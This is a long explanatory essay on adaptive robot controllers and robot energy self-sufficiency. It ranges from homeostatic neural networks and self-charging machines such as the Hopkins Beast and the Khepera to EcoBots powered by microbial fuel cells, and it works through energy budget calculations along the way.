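This time, the robots also evolved under reversed vision. Under normal vision, they scored well if they approached the light and kept their neurons in range throughout their lives. Under reversed vision, they scored well if they failed in the first half of their lives and succeeded in the second. The experiment therefore shows how one small network can change to suit two conditions, but it cannot show that stable neurons help a robot recover from a disruption that evolution never prepared it for.

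On its first encounter with reversed vision, the best robot mostly turned on the spot until its sensors went back to normal. Its score for approaching the light under reversed vision then rose steadily over the first 10,000 seconds. The score for staying in range began to rise only after about 5,000 seconds, so behaviour was already improving while the neurons were still unstable. The second score rose later because a neuron can move closer to its range without entering it.

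By the end of its life the robot approached the light in both conditions, and its neurons stayed in range when the sensors switched over. It could therefore change from one way of operating to the other without altering its connections. Ashby had shown that his homeostat could find a setting that was stable with one connection in either of two positions. Santos and colleagues regard their result as confirming this for an agent that moves around in its environment.

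They used the network's attractors to explain how a single set of connections could do both jobs. An attractor here is the state the three neurons would settle into if the light reaching the sensors were frozen. Because the robot keeps moving, the light keeps changing, and the attractor shifts before the neurons can reach it. After adaptation, the attractors under normal vision moved through four clusters in one order, and swapping the sensors to reverse the robot's vision was enough to make them move through the same clusters in the opposite order.

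Learning to cope with reversed vision also changed the robot's neural activity during normal vision, but the robot still approached the light just as well. In a network of three fully connected neurons, any change is likely to affect the whole network, and the paper does not claim that the same holds for larger systems such as brains. Still, the result counts against the common assumption that a network needs separate groups of neurons to learn a second behaviour without losing the first.

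### Robots unaffected by the swap

A neuron can also keep itself in range without changing any connections. Di Paolo, in *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators*, used the same neuron equation but turned the bias from a constant into a variable that follows

τᵇᵢ dbᵢ/dt = −(bᵢ + yᵢ).

The bias bᵢ drifts towards the opposite of the neuron's activity yᵢ. When yᵢ + bᵢ = 0, the firing rate is 0.5. Because the bias lags, the neuron overshoots and oscillates, but its firing rate averages 0.5 over time whatever input it receives. A steady increase in light alters the pattern for at most one cycle before the neuron compensates. The neuron therefore cannot store the light's brightness in its level of activity.

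Di Paolo evolved robots with these neurons to approach lamps and compared them with robots whose biases were fixed. Without disruption, the fixed-bias robots did better, with an average score of 0.56 against 0.35 to 0.42 for the oscillating robots, which took longer to reach the lamp. When he swapped the sensors, the robots with the fastest oscillations continued along their paths undisturbed. They could also manage with one sensor if it faced forwards. One fixed-bias robot that he examined in detail depended heavily on one sensor and achieved almost nothing without it.

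The fast oscillators succeeded because of the way they searched. A typical robot drove forwards, rotated about three quarters of a turn on the spot, backed up and rotated again. If it was facing roughly towards the lamp during a rotation, the extra light made the rotation smaller, which bent the robot's path towards the lamp. This effect depended little on which sensor received the light.

Di Paolo also tested whether fast oscillation alone was enough, using fast oscillators that did not return to a fixed average. Robots with these oscillators learned the task well, but under reversed vision one type kept less than 1 per cent of its original score. Slower oscillations, closer to the pace of the robot's movements, also made the robots less robust. He proposed that a system is likely to be robust if its parts cannot specialise, because success then depends on coordination across the whole.

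These robots never went through a period of failure, so Di Paolo called them robust rather than adaptive. Keeping the neurons' average activity constant helped during evolution, by ruling out controllers that relied on a single neuron or sensor, but did not repair anything during a robot's life. Di Paolo warned that real nervous systems may achieve robustness in other ways.

### Random changes without evolution

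Pitonakova (2013), in *Ultrastable Neuroendocrine Robot Controller*, returned to Ashby's original idea of random change. Her simulated robot starts with random connections and is not evolved. Eight sensors around its body measure how close objects are, and each excites its own neuron, which connects to both motors. While an object remains close, the neuron's activity stays high and a variable that Pitonakova calls "irritation" builds up. When irritation passes a threshold, the neuron's connections may change by a random amount, which tends to be larger when the neuron is more active.

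A connection that has lasted for some time is less likely to change. If its age is a seconds, the probability that it changes when irritation passes the threshold is

P = 0.8 (1 − a/167) + 0.2.

A new connection is therefore certain to change, while one that has lasted 167 seconds has only a 0.2 probability of changing. This partly solves a problem with the homeostat, which could discard a good setting because of a single disturbance.

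In 50 runs, the share of time the robots spent hitting obstacles fell from about 20 per cent to about 5 per cent in the first trial. Pitonakova then let robots train for two minutes before disrupting them. In one test she reversed the motors' direction, so the robots steered the opposite way. In others she increased the random noise in the sensors from its usual level of 0.1. Robots left undisturbed for six minutes after training spent a median of 2.79 per cent of the time hitting obstacles.

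| Disruption | Time hitting obstacles, first six minutes | Next six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Motors reversed | 8.32% | 1.83% |
| Sensor noise of 0.3 | 1.75% | 1.09% |
| Sensor noise of 0.4 | 7.72% | 2.65% |
| Sensor noise of 0.5 | 6.57% | 6.32% |

The robots recovered fully from reversed motors. At the highest noise level they did not recover, because the noise alone kept the neurons highly active, and the connections between neurons kept changing whether or not they worked well. Robots that happened to meet few obstacles during training were also worse at avoiding them later. *Visual adaptation* notes that studies of people wearing distorting goggles have likewise found that adaptation depends on activity.

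A larger version of the controller also had to make the robot collect minerals, take them back to a base and recharge. Hormones from artificial glands determined which task the robot did, and the glands also adjusted themselves at random. With recharging switched off, robots in the largest arena collected a median of 35.45 per cent of the minerals in the first trial after a motor reversal and 40.51 per cent in the second, close to the 41.78 per cent collected by undisturbed robots. With sensor noise of 0.4, they collected 27.20 per cent and then 24.11 per cent, so they did not adapt to the noise.

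Random search is dangerous for a machine that can run out of energy. A robot could use up its charge before its appetite gland had adjusted itself enough to work properly, so Pitonakova gave the robots an emergency supply during this period, which an animal would not have. The gland also became unstable later if the robot went without food for long.

Pitonakova's random changes avoid the fault that Di Paolo found in his own rules, and her robot has more than one task. However, she herself tied each neuron's stability to useful behaviour. A neuron that stops changing only when nothing is near its sensor will keep changing until the robot avoids obstacles. She lists the need for a designer to specify what each neuron regulates as a limitation of the controller, and suggests that more complex controllers would probably need artificial evolution to do this. She also argues that her results make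 a separate model of the robot's own body unnecessary for adaptation, although other engineers have used such models to help damaged robots recover.

### Telling a good setting from a lucky one

*Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots* (Baldini, 2026), a more recent doctoral thesis, examines which general features a robot needs to change its behaviour while operating. It uses robots with very little computing power so that a sophisticated controller cannot hide what makes adaptation possible. The experiments cover faults inside the robot, changes in the environment and robots that adapt to one another. Baldini considers mechanisms for this kind of adaptation to be still at an early stage of development.

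The thesis identifies several requirements, including that robots evaluate their own behaviour and re-evaluate it later. Re-evaluation is needed because of what Baldini calls "situationality", in which outside circumstances determine how well a robot performs regardless of its abilities. For example, a robot in an empty corner will avoid obstacles perfectly even with useless connections, and it may keep those connections if it evaluates itself only there. A short evaluation creates a similar problem because it may well coincide with an unusually easy or difficult situation.

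Baldini also stresses that a robot has to regulate when it adapts and how strongly. Pitonakova's controller does this simply, making bigger changes when a neuron is more active and changing older connections less often. Di Paolo's neurons start changing as soon as they leave their range and stop when they return to it.

According to Baldini, some evaluation criteria tend to produce one particular behaviour, while others permit a wide variety. Keeping neurons in range is a very permissive criterion, because a neuron may be just as stable when the robot spins on the spot as when it approaches a lamp. To get a robot that reliably approached lamps, Di Paolo had to add a second criterion of his own during evolution.

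## Can robots find and manage their own energy?

Pitonakova's simulated robots had an emergency supply of energy, but a real robot has only its battery and whatever energy it can find. Energy self-sufficiency is a robot's ability to obtain the energy it uses without human help. The engineer Ioannis Ieropoulos includes a version of this in his definition of an autonomous robot, which must collect enough energy from its environment to do tasks that need more than it started with. NASA's Spirit rover met this standard on Mars with solar panels. Solar panels work poorly indoors, where a household cleaning robot could need between 1 and 14 days of charging for a single cleaning job, so most indoor robots have had to find a charger.

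### The tortoises and their hutch

The neurophysiologist Grey Walter showed his robot tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in Bristol in December 1949. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland used Walter's unpublished notes, photographs and circuit diagrams to work out what the tortoises did.

Each tortoise had one driven wheel at the front, which also steered, and a photocell on the same upright shaft, so the photocell always faced the way the wheel was heading. In the dark, the shaft turned continuously, so the tortoise moved forwards in loops while its photocell scanned the room. Two valves amplified the photocell's signal and controlled two relays. A moderate light switched one relay, which stopped the steering and ran the driving motor at full speed, so the tortoise moved roughly towards the light. A very bright light also switched the other relay, which restarted the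 steering and made the tortoise veer away. If something pushed its shell, the amplifier became an oscillator, and the tortoise butted, turned and recoiled until it was free, without responding to light.

Walter planned for the tortoise to recharge itself without a battery gauge. As its batteries ran down, the valves amplified the signal less, so a light that had repelled the tortoise no longer did. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. The lamp would repel a freshly charged tortoise, but a depleted one would drive in, and the charger would hold it still until it was fully charged. Then the lamp would repel it again.

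Boden counted Walter's robots Elmer and Elsie as machines that stop periodically to recharge, but the evidence for this is weak. Holland found no record of the whole recharging cycle ever working with complete success. A newsreel shows Elsie heading straight for the hutch, but someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot. Walter thought that, if left alone, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside". The lamp set fire to the first hutch, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but never a charger. Long-exposure photographs do show that Elsie could find the way into the hutch by its light, but this was easier than recharging.

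### Plugging into the wall

There is better evidence for a machine that engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland built in the early 1960s. *The Mobile Automaton*, the laboratory's 1962 account, describes a robot that drew its power from the ordinary electrical outlets in the laboratory's halls. Later versions became known as the Hopkins Beast.

The robot felt its way along the wall with a retractable arm. Two switches on the arm kept contact with the wall, and two more responded to the outline of an outlet's cover plate. Once its battery fell to a preset level, the robot stopped at the next outlet it reached and pushed two prongs into the socket. If current flowed, it stayed until its ammeter showed a sufficient charge. If not, it withdrew the prongs and looked for another outlet. A bumper detected obstacles, and four sensors that rested on the floor dropped when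 they reached the edge of a staircase, which made the robot stop, back up and turn. A fixed logical network turned 17 on-off inputs into the six on-off outputs that determined everything the robot did.

The robot once ran for 21 hours without help, circling two halls and two connecting corridors and recharging from four outlets about 25 times, or roughly once every 50 minutes. It coped with door jambs, vending machines and banisters that nobody had rearranged for it, but it could use only outlets at one height.

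The engineers planned to add sonar so the robot could travel down the middle of a hall and touch the wall only when it needed an outlet. The Computer History Museum's *The Beast at Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab* lists sonar, touch sensors and video imaging devices on the Model II. Moravec (1998) writes in *Hopkins Beast* that a photocell circuit later let the larger machine spot outlets from a distance. In *Autonomous Systems*, Watson and Scheidt (2005) give 1964 as the date of a demonstration of a rover that found outlets and plugged itself in.

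### Lamps that compete for power

The laboratory's outlets supplied as much power as the robot could take, but in the early 1990s the computer scientist Luc Steels and the ethologist David McFarland devised an arena in Brussels where power could run short. Steels's *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* describes small Lego robots built around a pocket computer. Each had infrared sensors, bumpers, a battery gauge and two pairs of light sensors, one sensitive to blue light and the other to yellow.

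A blue light marked the charging station. When a robot drove between the station's two discs, rods at its top and bottom touched the discs and current flowed. Boxes elsewhere in the arena held yellow lamps that drew on the same energy source. When all the lamps were fully on, they drained the station, but a robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box. The lamps slowly brightened again, so the robots had to keep returning to them. A 1995 account published by Ars Electronica calls the lamps "parasites", and Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* describes the knocking as work "paid in energy".

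Every behaviour in Steels's program ran all the time, with nothing choosing between them, and each added its own amount to the speeds of the two motors. The attraction to blue light grew as the battery emptied. Incoming current cancelled the robot's normal forward motion, so it stood still while charging. As the battery filled, it drew less current and the robot drove off. If the lamps were taking most of the power, the current also fell, and the robot left with its battery still low. A second quantity, which rose when the robot needed energy and the station had little power available, then increased its attraction to yellow light. The robot drove at a box, hit it and backed away as it would from any obstacle. It repeated this until the lamp dimmed, without a programmed number of knocks.

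With two robots, one could charge while the other dimmed the lamps. Observers who did not know the program took this for cooperation. Steels says he set up the arena so that a single robot could not survive, but he also reports that the system worked with one robot as well as with two. Readers can therefore more safely treat the need for a partner as a design aim than as an experimental result. The robots were prototypes, and Steels was still building a version that could run for days.

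### The basic cycle and its budget

McFarland described the life of a self-sufficient robot as a basic cycle of work, finding fuel and refuelling. Work is whatever task the robot is meant to do, such as cleaning a floor. The cycle can repeat indefinitely only if each refuelling replaces the energy the robot has used since the last one.

Suppose a robot uses 20 watts (W) whenever it moves. It works for 110 minutes and then searches for the charger for 10, so it uses 40 watt-hours in two hours. At the charger, its battery gains energy at a net rate of 40 W, so recharging takes an hour. The robot therefore works for 110 minutes of each 180-minute cycle, or 61 per cent of the time.

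More generally, if it works for a time W, searches for a time S, uses power P while moving and charges at a net rate C, recharging takes P(W + S)/C. The share of the cycle spent working is

W / [(W + S)(1 + P/C)].

The search and a slow charger both reduce this share. A 40 Wh battery can power only two hours of work and search combined, so every extra minute of searching takes a minute away from work. A slower charger doesn't shorten those two hours, but it makes the robot stand still for longer afterwards.

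| | Work (minutes) | Search (minutes) | Charging (minutes) | Share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 110 | 10 | 60 | 61% |
| Search takes 30 minutes | 90 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Search takes 60 minutes | 60 | 60 | 60 | 33% |
| Charger supplies a net 20 W | 110 | 10 | 120 | 46% |
| Charger supplies a net 10 W | 110 | 10 | 240 | 31% |
| 60-minute search and a net 10 W | 60 | 60 | 240 | 17% |
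| Search takes 120 minutes | 0 | 120 | 60 | 0% |

In the last row, the robot keeps itself going but does nothing else, and it reaches the charger with an empty battery, so it would stop on the way if the search took any longer. It also cannot sustain itself if the net charging rate falls to zero. A robot whose electronics use 5 W while it stands at the charger gains a net 40 W from a 45 W supply but nothing from a 5 W supply, however long it waits. The lamps in Brussels threatened the robots in this way.

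One long search can strand a robot, so the average search time is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose that searches take 10 minutes on average and that the robot is equally likely to find the charger in any minute of searching. The chance that a search outlasts a reserve of r minutes is then e^(−r/10). A robot that starts searching with 10 minutes of charge left will run flat in 37 per cent of its searches. With 30 minutes left, it will run flat in 5 per cent, and will still more likely than not be stranded within 14 searches. With an hour left, the figure is about 0.25 per cent.

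Such caution reduces working time only slightly. A robot that stops work with 30 minutes of charge left and finds the charger in the usual 10 minutes still has some charge when it arrives, so it needs only 50 minutes to fill its battery. It works for 90 minutes out of 150, or 60 per cent of the time. Even the robot with an hour in reserve works for 57 per cent of the time. Caution would reduce working time more if the charger were always far away, because a cautious robot makes the journey more often.

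### Choosing between two needs

A robot with one need only has to decide when to stop work and refuel. McFarland's two-resource problem adds a second need that the first resource cannot meet. For example, an animal that needs food and water may find them in different places, and its supply of one keeps falling while it takes in the other. The lamps and the charger in Brussels did not quite pose this problem, because the robots went to both to meet the same need, energy.

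A robot that always goes for whichever resource is in shorter supply can run out even when both are within reach. Suppose a robot uses one unit of fuel and one unit of coolant every minute. Each source supplies five units a minute, and the journey between them takes four minutes. If the robot spends one minute at each source, the round trip takes ten minutes. It gains five units of each resource and uses ten, so both supplies run down.

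If the robot stays for T minutes at each source, it gains 5T units of each resource per round and uses 2T + 8, so it breaks even when T is 2 minutes 40 seconds. It is away from each source for T + 8 minutes at a time, so with tanks that hold 20 units, each stay can last at most 12 minutes. Any stay between these two limits will keep the robot going.

The robot therefore has to keep collecting one resource even after it runs lower on the other, but not for too long. One remedy is to make its motivation to seek a resource depend both on how much it lacks and on how near or plentiful the resource is. A robot beside the fuel will then keep refuelling for a while even when it needs coolant slightly more. Many later robots with artificial needs also act on whichever motivation is strongest.

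### A robot that evolved to return

The engineers at Johns Hopkins chose the battery level at which their robot looked for an outlet, but in 1996 Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada described an experiment in Lausanne in which nobody chose this threshold. They used the Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot 55 mm across, in a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm. A small tower of lamps stood in one corner above a patch of floor painted black. When the robot passed over the patch, its battery instantly became full.

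A neural network with twelve inputs controlled the robot. Eight inputs came from proximity sensors, two from ambient light sensors, one from a sensor for floor brightness and one from a sensor for the battery. Five hidden neurons connected the inputs to the two motors and also fed back into themselves, so the robot's response could depend on what had just happened. A full battery lasted 50 controller steps, or about 20 seconds. Each robot started with a full battery and could run for at most 150 steps.

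At every step, a robot earned

Φ = V(1 − i),

where V measured the average speed of the wheels and i was the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both between 0 and 1. It therefore scored well for moving fast and keeping away from walls. Nothing in the formula refers to the battery or the black patch, and the robot earned nothing while it was on the patch. It could have done reasonably well by spinning in the middle of the arena until its battery ran out.

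Artificial evolution ran on the physical robot for ten days, through 240 generations of 100 controllers. By about the 200th generation, the best controllers were driving the robot across the arena in long paths, avoiding the walls, and entering the charging area only when the battery was almost empty. They left as soon as the battery was full. In one recorded run, the robot returned each time with about a tenth of its charge left. Floreano and Mondada also started the best robot from four points equally far from the charging area. It avoided the area when its battery was full and drove straight there when it had enough charge for only six more steps. One hidden neuron had low activity most of the time but became steadily more active once the battery was nearly empty.

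Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, call returning to the charger a "self-selected" goal because it emerged as a means of earning more points. That is a fair description, since they did not specify the behaviour, but their scoring rewarded it more directly than the term suggests. They added up the points over a robot's whole life, and a robot that never recharged could earn them for only 50 of the 150 steps. Any controller that happened to cross the black patch, where robots recharged, got more time to score.

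Further tests showed that the robot used the light to find the charging area. When the researchers moved the light to another corner but left the charging area where it was, the robot went to the light and stayed near it until its battery was empty. When they stopped the black patch from recharging the battery, the robot circled there until it ran out. No individual robot adapted to a light in a new corner during its life, but further evolution of the population produced a fully adapted controller in about 20 generations, a tenth of the time that evolution from scratch had taken.

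The evolved robot also kept almost no energy in reserve. The best controllers reached the charging area with about a second of movement left, so the robot would have run out of energy on a slightly longer trip. This timing earned the most points in an arena where the light never moved.

The battery was simulated, so "fatal" overstates what happened when it ran out. The real one lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to charge, and the two researchers estimated that evolution at that pace would have taken about six years. During evolution, the robot drew its actual power through a cable from a workstation, so running out of simulated charge did not affect the power supply to its motors. The charge at which the robot turned back evolved, but the experimenters set the point at which it stopped by making a full battery last 50 steps.

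### Battery packs and humanoids

In the 2000s the Cyber Rodent project in Japan, led by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, gave robots two tasks that animals have, survival and reproduction. The robots had to capture battery packs scattered over the floor to survive, and they could reproduce by copying their programs to one another through infrared ports, though people built all the bodies. Some of the project's work combined learning during a robot's life with evolution across generations. In this work, an agent's chance of leaving offspring depended on its energy level when it met another agent, so the experimenters did not have to score it separately. The researchers ran these experiments largely in simulation, then transferred the results to two real robots.

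The most recent robots change their own batteries or recharge without help, if their makers' descriptions are accurate. The Chinese company UBTech says that its humanoid Walker S2, introduced in July 2025, walks to a station and swaps a depleted battery for a charged one in about three minutes, while a second battery keeps it running. The American company Figure said in October 2025 that its Figure 03 charges through coils in its feet when it steps onto a stand. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics said that the production version of its Atlas goes to a station when its charge is low, swaps its own batteries and returns to work.

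A company would want battery swapping because it lets the robot spend more of its time working. If the robot in the earlier example swapped its battery in three minutes instead of charging for an hour, it would work for 110 minutes out of 123, or 89 per cent of the time. Each 40 Wh would still take an hour to charge, but the charging would happen in the station, and somebody would have to buy the spare batteries.

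A maker's video can show that a robot can swap its battery, but the failure rate matters more for self-sufficiency. A robot that swaps its battery every two hours or so, and fails once in a thousand attempts, will need rescuing about every three months. The 1962 figures of 21 hours and 25 recharges are modest, but they cover a whole period of unaided operation, which a demonstration of one swap cannot do.

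### What people still supply

All these robots depend on a charger that people built and power that people generate. The University of Antwerp's *Collaborative Robot Swarms Powered by Ambient Energy (AmbientSwarms)*, a project that runs from 2023 to 2027, aims to run swarm robots for years on energy harvested from their surroundings. Such robots generally run for a few hours at best, and charging stations, powered floors and wireless charging all need a power grid. agrifoodTEF's *Mobile Robot Station*, a less ambitious solution for farm robots, is a shipping container with solar panels and a charger. People take it to the field and can also connect it to the grid or a generator.

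Mars rovers have no charging station. *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, an article in The Engineer, reported that the rover Opportunity had driven 30 km, more than 50 times its planned distance. Opportunity gathered its own energy from sunlight for over 14 years, until a dust storm in 2018 blocked the light and NASA lost contact with it. Ieropoulos and his colleagues have built robots that run on food, another energy source that needs no grid.

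A robot that obtains all its own energy still wears out. Suppose that ageing halves the capacity of the 40 Wh battery, so that the robot can move for only an hour at a time. If it spends 10 minutes searching for the charger and 30 minutes charging, it works for 50 minutes of each 90-minute cycle. That is 56 per cent of the time, which is not much worse than before. But its largest possible reserve has also halved, and once the battery holds less than the search requires, the robot will stop for good unless it gets a new one. Walker S2 could put in a newer battery if someone left one at the station. Nobody has designed it to make a battery or to replace the motors in its own arms, so its energy supply still depends on parts that it cannot renew by itself.

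## Can a robot live on food digested by microbes?

A robot that runs on food needs no charger, and unlike a solar-powered rover it could work in a sewer or in the dark. Since 2000, engineers in Florida and Bristol have built several small robots of this kind. The robots cannot digest food themselves, so they carry microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electrons that an electrode collects as current. Part of each robot is therefore alive. The bacteria make their own parts, which no battery-powered robot does. This raises the question of whether carrying bacteria brings a robot any closer to making its own parts.

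### From food to current

A microbial fuel cell has two chambers with a membrane between them and an electrode in each. The bacteria live in the anode chamber, in water that contains food but no oxygen. Like other cells that live on food, they get energy by oxidising it, which means removing electrons from it. If the food is glucose and the bacteria oxidise it completely, each molecule gives up 24 electrons and 24 protons:

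C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6H₂O → 6CO₂ + 24H⁺ + 24e⁻.

Many bacteria pass these electrons to oxygen when it is present. The anode chamber has no oxygen, so the electrons go to the electrode instead. *Energetically Autonomous Robots*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, describes three ways for them to get there. The simplest is to add a chemical such as methylene blue, which enters the bacteria, picks up electrons and releases them at the electrode, but it degrades after three or four weeks. Some bacteria make their own carrier by turning sulphate into sulphide. Others, such as *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, settle on the electrode and pass electrons directly to it.

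The electrons then flow through a wire to the cathode, and on the way they can charge a capacitor or turn a motor. The protons reach the cathode through the membrane. There, oxygen from the air takes up both and forms water:

6O₂ + 24H⁺ + 24e⁻ → 12H₂O.

Together, the two reactions have the same result as respiration in an animal. The fuel cell keeps them apart, so the electrons must pass through a circuit to reach the oxygen. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues explain in *Artificial symbiosis* that the circuit gets only a small portion of the energy because the bacteria use the rest to stay alive.

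Earlier cells used ferricyanide at the cathode instead of oxygen. In bench tests, ferricyanide gave about twice the power for the first week, then degraded while the oxygen cathodes improved. A robot also cannot find more ferricyanide, but it can get oxygen from the air almost everywhere.

### Slugs, sugar and flies

The Bristol group first tried to get energy from slugs. Under its plan, robots would collect the slugs and take them to a stationary tank, where microbes would turn them into methane for a separate fuel cell. The prototype, SlugBot, had an arm that could find and pick up slugs, but *The Engineer* reported that the methane system could never have produced enough energy to run it. The University of the West of England's *Towards True Robot Autonomy* adds that the slug in the demonstration was plastic and that the prototype could not navigate, so it could not return to the tank.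 The team that then sought money for the next stage included David McFarland, who described the basic cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling.

In Florida, Stuart Wilkinson built Gastrobot, also called Gastronome or Chew-Chew, the first robot to run on microbial fuel cells. Its bacteria broke down refined sugar to charge nickel-cadmium batteries, and it moved in one direction along fixed tracks. It needed 18 hours of charging to move for 15 minutes, according to the University of the West of England's *EcoBot I*.

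EcoBot-I, the Bristol group's next robot, weighed 960 grams and had no batteries. Its eight fuel cells, which contained *E. coli* fed on sugar, charged a bank of capacitors. After every 30 seconds of charging, the robot drove towards a light for about two seconds, and it covered 80 cm in 20 minutes. *Imitating Metabolism* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and Melhuish, 2003) puts its efficiency at around 1.56 per cent. The robot depended on methylene blue and ferricyanide, which it could not replace, and its own by-products eventually poisoned it.

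EcoBot-II, which CORDIS's *Waste powers autonomous robots* dates to 2004, used neither chemical. Its cells took oxygen from the air and contained a mixed community of bacteria from sewage sludge, in which some species could live on the waste of others. The researchers put one dead fly into each of the eight cells. The bacteria digested the flies except for fibrous parts of the wings and legs. The robot moved towards a light, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. Before each run, the researchers discharged the cells through a resistor so that food left in the sludge would add as little as possible to the result.

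### One burst of movement

In *Energetically autonomous robots* (2006), Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues give the average output of one of these cells as about 20 microwatts. The robot in the earlier energy budget used 20 watts while moving, so it would need a million such cells. At 78 grams each, they would weigh 78 tonnes.

EcoBot-II ran on so little power by storing charge and acting in bursts. The cells charged six capacitors until the voltage reached an upper threshold, when a circuit connected the motors, the sensors and the radio. These drained the capacitors until the voltage fell to a lower threshold, and the circuit switched everything off again. With only one threshold, the motors would pull the voltage below it as soon as they started, and the circuit would switch them off.

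A capacitor of C farads holds ½CV² joules at V volts, so each burst releases

E = ½C(V₁² − V₂²).

Melhuish and colleagues do not state C, V₁ or V₂ for EcoBot-II, but we can estimate them. In the runs on flies over 50 cm, the robot used 2.67 joules in 42 moves, or 0.064 joules a move. EcoBot-I worked between 2.83 and 1.93 volts. If EcoBot-II used the same thresholds, then

0.064 = ½C(2.83² − 1.93²) = 2.14C,

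and C comes to about 0.03 farads. The capacitors would hold 0.120 joules when the motors started and 0.056 joules when they stopped.

The 42 moves took 6.19 hours, or about nine minutes each. The eight cells had to supply 0.064 joules for each move, which required 0.12 milliwatts in total, or 15 microwatts per cell. This fits the reported average well. Each burst of movement lasted only two or three seconds, so the robot used about 25 milliwatts while active, roughly 200 times what the cells were supplying.

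The Bristol researchers call this pattern "pulsed behaviour" and point out that it makes doing nothing a useful option, because a robot that acts as soon as it can may never save enough energy for a more demanding task. EcoBot-II did not decide whether to act or wait, because its thresholds were fixed and it was idle while it charged.

### Eleven days on eight flies

In the endurance runs, EcoBot-II started six metres from the light and ran until it stopped for good. It lasted 11 days on average and 12 at most, and covered about two metres. The results table lists 150 moves in 264 hours, or about one every hour and three quarters. The paper's summary that it moved about 2 cm every 14 minutes for 12 days cannot be right, because that would make more than 1,200 moves and almost 25 metres. *Artificial symbiosis* gives 14 minutes as the average for the 50 cm runs, when the flies were fresh.

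People put the flies into EcoBot-II, moistened its cathodes with artificial seawater every day for roughly the first five days, and added rainwater each week. The run is good evidence that bacteria can power a small robot from unrefined food, but the robot was not energy self-sufficient, because it could not obtain food on its own.

Melhuish and colleagues also measured how much of the energy in each food became electricity. They burned dried flies in a calorimeter and found 87.68 joules of energy per fly. The averages for each food were as follows:

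| Food | Single cell, oxygen cathode | Single cell, ferricyanide cathode | EcoBot-II over 50 cm, oxygen cathodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 0.22% | 2.48% | 0.07% |
| Rotten peach | 9.58% | 34.70% | 0.75% |
| Dead flies | 15.90% | 10.75% | 0.39% |

This comparison puts sugar at a disadvantage. The cells received about the same weight of each food, but peaches and flies are mostly water, so the sugar contained about ten times as much energy as the peach. This difference does not fully explain sugar's poor result, because with oxygen cathodes sugar also produced the least electricity, 2.83 joules compared with 11.85 for peach and 40.30 for flies. Surplus food may have contributed, since Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman had found with earlier cells that it can inhibit the microbes.

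The efficiency figures for the whole robot are low partly because each short run ended when the robot reached the light, and by then the bacteria had probably digested little of the food. In the endurance runs, efficiency rose to 1.35 per cent, as the robot produced 9.5 joules of useful output from flies containing 701 joules. When the researchers moistened the cathodes with ferricyanide instead, the robot made 296 moves in 45 hours and its efficiency reached 2.64 per cent. It did more work in less time, but it needed people to supply the ferricyanide.

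### A robot with a gut

EcoBot-II also had no way to remove its waste. EcoBot-III, which the group presented in 2010, collected food and water, digested the food and expelled what was left. It drew food into an artificial stomach and pumped the resulting liquid to 48 fuel cells in two tiers. Liquid that overflowed from the upper tier fed the lower one, then returned to a tank for another pass. Once a day, a pump emptied the undigested sediment into a litter tray by squeezing it along a tube, as a colon does.

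Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) tested the robot EcoBot-III in a closed arena, where it moved along a steel track between supplies of wastewater and tap water. They report that it ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical failure required human intervention. The robot was also designed to attract flies with pheromones and ultraviolet light, but flies did not power this run.

Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) put EcoBot-III's efficiency at 1 per cent of the chemical energy in its food. This number has weaker support than those for EcoBot-II because the abstract of the group's paper gives no efficiency. It is, however, close to the 1.35 per cent of the endurance runs. The magazine contrasted EcoBot-III with EATR, a military project whose designers intended to burn plant matter. Burning extracts more of the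 energy, but microbes can use a wider variety of food.

EcoBot-III came much closer to energy self-sufficiency than its predecessors, but during those seven days it gathered food to power the gathering of more food. In McFarland's terms, its basic cycle left almost no room for work. The robot also did not have to keep its bacteria warm, because the arena had a thermostat. Ieropoulos and his colleagues had written in 2003 that a robot with living fuel cells would have to control the cells' temperature, acidity and liquid level, and that imitating homeostasis would be a significant challenge.

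EcoBot-III's run ended when a pump broke. The robot had no way to replace the pump, whereas bacteria that die can leave descendants to replace them. In *Human Waste-Powered Robots May Be Future of Machines*, an InnovationNewsDaily article in Scientific American, the group's microbiologist, John Greenman, says the fuel cells could last 20 or 30 years if fed, since "there's nothing mechanical to go wrong with them". That estimate is optimistic, but other researchers had kept a stack of sludge-based cells running for five years.

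Later work in Bristol turned to urine as a fuel and to robots that feed in water. The Register's *Boffins build R2-WEE-2* (2013) describes an artificial heart that could pump urine to an EcoBot's fuel cells. Row-bot, a floating robot modelled on a rowing insect called the water boatman, was designed to feed on dirty water. In *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots*, Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016) designed a soft mouth and a fuel-cell stomach for aquatic robots. The mouth made it possible to connect several stomachs in series, which is difficult in water. They say the design shows the potential for such robots, which is a weaker claim than saying that one has run for a long time without help.

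### Is this an artificial metabolism?

The Bristol researchers called EcoBot-I's power supply an "artificial metabolism". The phrase fits the part of metabolism that breaks down food for energy, but not the part that builds and repairs a body. The bacteria in an EcoBot do both, but they only build more bacteria. The robot receives only electric current, which it uses to run motors, pumps and a radio. By Boden's standards, the robot has energy to power its behaviour but no metabolism that maintains its body.

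"Artificial" is also an odd word for a metabolism that is entirely natural and belongs to the bacteria. The builders seem to have recognised this. In the 2006 paper, they say that a food-powered robot needs either an artificial metabolism or, as in EcoBot-II, a partnership between a machine and a biological system, which they call a "robot symbiote". They also borrow the biologist Stuart Kauffman's definition of an autonomous agent, a self-reproducing system that can perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle, but drop the requirement to reproduce. That is reasonable for engineers who want a robot to inspect sewers, but it removes the part of the definition that would require the robot to make anything of its own.

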